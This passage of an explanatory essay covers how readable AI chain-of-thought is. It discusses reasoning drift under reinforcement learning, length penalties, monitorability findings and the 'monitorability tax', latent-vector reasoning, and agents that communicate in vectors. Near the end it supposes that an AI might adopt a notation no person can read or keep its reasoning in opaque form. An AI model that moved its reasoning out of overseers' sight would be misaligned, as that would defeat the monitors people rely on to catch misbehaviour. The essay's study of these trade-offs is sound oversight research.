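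When the researchers trained the same Llama or Gemma model several times from different random seeds, the resulting models were worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, so they had not drifted towards a shared language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) leaves open whether an AI monitor could understand text that people can't. This experiment suggests that even a closely related model might struggle, though the reasoning in this experiment drifted much less than that of some leading models.

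Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that keeping reasoning readable may be impossible without harming performance. The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a problem right 60 per cent of the time and a model learns to get it right 99.9 per cent of the time. By this measure, the model has drifted from human behaviour even if it explains every step in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a correct answer followed humanlike but mistaken reasoning, the words would have changed their meaning. But a model could also write new, correct reasoning that people can follow, as a mathematician does with a new proof.

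### Do length penalties help?

Developers can also reward models for shorter reasoning. The method in *ExpThink* (2026) reduced the use of words that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait", by 78.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 per cent, so much of the removed text was unnecessary.

A cruder penalty can remove reasoning that the model needs. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every step severely damaged performance on hard maths. With a selective penalty, the model reached the same average accuracy as with one spread evenly over the steps, but used 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

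These experiments are about length, and a shorter chain of thought isn't always easier to read. Removing "Wait" from a readable passage doesn't make an unreadable one clearer. If an unreadable passage helps the model reach the answer, a length penalty that keeps useful steps would presumably keep that passage too. Korbak and colleagues also warn that length penalties could lead a model to leave important steps out of its written reasoning. A reader might then understand every sentence but still be unable to follow the argument.

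Other kinds of training could have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding a chain of thought for its style, or for avoiding offensive content, might make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions. Even rewards for good final answers can affect the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both. But training the reasoning directly might also make it safer, so they don't recommend ruling it out.

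The combined effect on monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, has varied. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce it, according to *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

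### What a system gains from readable steps

A system can benefit from written reasoning even if no person ever reads it. Suppose it makes a mistake at step 30 of a 50-step solution, and each step takes a second to work out and a tenth of a second to reread. If it can read its own steps, it can find the mistake in at most 5 seconds and redo the last 21 steps in 21 seconds, which takes at most 26 seconds in total. If it has kept only the final result, it has to start again, which takes 50 seconds, and it may repeat the mistake.

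Written steps also allow outside checks, since calculators, compilers and proof checkers can't use a network's internal vectors directly. *LaTER* (2026) describes a model that explores a problem in vectors, then switches to text to verify its ideas and write the answer. After training, it scored 80.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. That was 10 points higher than with reasoning entirely in text, and it used 33 per cent fewer tokens. The combination makes sense because a model explores better with its options open but needs a definite claim to check.

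Text also stops small errors from building up. If an internal value changes slightly but the model still chooses the word "seven", the next step starts from the same word. A vector that returns directly to the bottom layer carries the change into the next step. Wang and colleagues found this kind of instability over longer runs when they trained a model with no more than one round of feedback. Including two rounds in 3 per cent of the training batches kept its predictions stable for at least 30 rounds.

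A written result is also easy to reuse. A different model can read it, and so can a successor with completely new weights, which probably couldn't interpret its predecessor's vectors without special training. Copies of the same model don't have this problem. *Beyond tokens* describes agents that pass internal vectors to each other directly, so the receiver doesn't have to process a written message. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model might therefore let them communicate in vectors and use text only with other companies' systems or with people.

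All these benefits come from steps that are definite and that the intended reader understands. English allows such steps, but so do computer code, formal logic and a well-documented private notation. A system that redesigned itself to be easier to repair might choose a notation that no person could read.

### Who would pay for legibility?

More processing power can favour either kind of reasoning. Suppose an AI can plan a delivery schedule in text, using 10 units of computing, or in vectors, using 4. A program can check the text and catch errors that would otherwise waste 200 units each. If 5 per cent of schedules contain an error, text saves an average of 10 units per schedule and takes only 6 more to produce, so the AI should use it. If the AI becomes more reliable and only 1 per cent contain an error, text saves an average of just 2 units, so vectors are the better choice.

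If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the extra cost of text falls to 0.6 units, and text is worthwhile again even with an error rate of 1 per cent. Cheaper computing can therefore offset the fall in the value of readable steps as the AI becomes more skilled. But the AI may have a better use for the computing power that vectors would save, especially if its rivals use theirs to think for longer.

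Developers can use extra computing to make a model's reasoning easier to read. The 2025 OpenAI study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's abilities and be easier to monitor. The researchers call the additional computing a "monitorability tax". Developers can spare this computing more easily when they have more processing power, but one that does so while its competitors don't is still at a disadvantage. For this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because others might go further with the technique even if OpenAI didn't.

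An AI with plenty of processing power would probably keep records it could read of the reasoning it expected to check, reuse or repair, and leave the rest in whatever form was most efficient. It would choose a form that people could also read if it needed their cooperation, or if its developers had made legibility one of its goals. Otherwise, its reasoning could become harder for anyone else to understand even as the AI itself came to understand it more easily.
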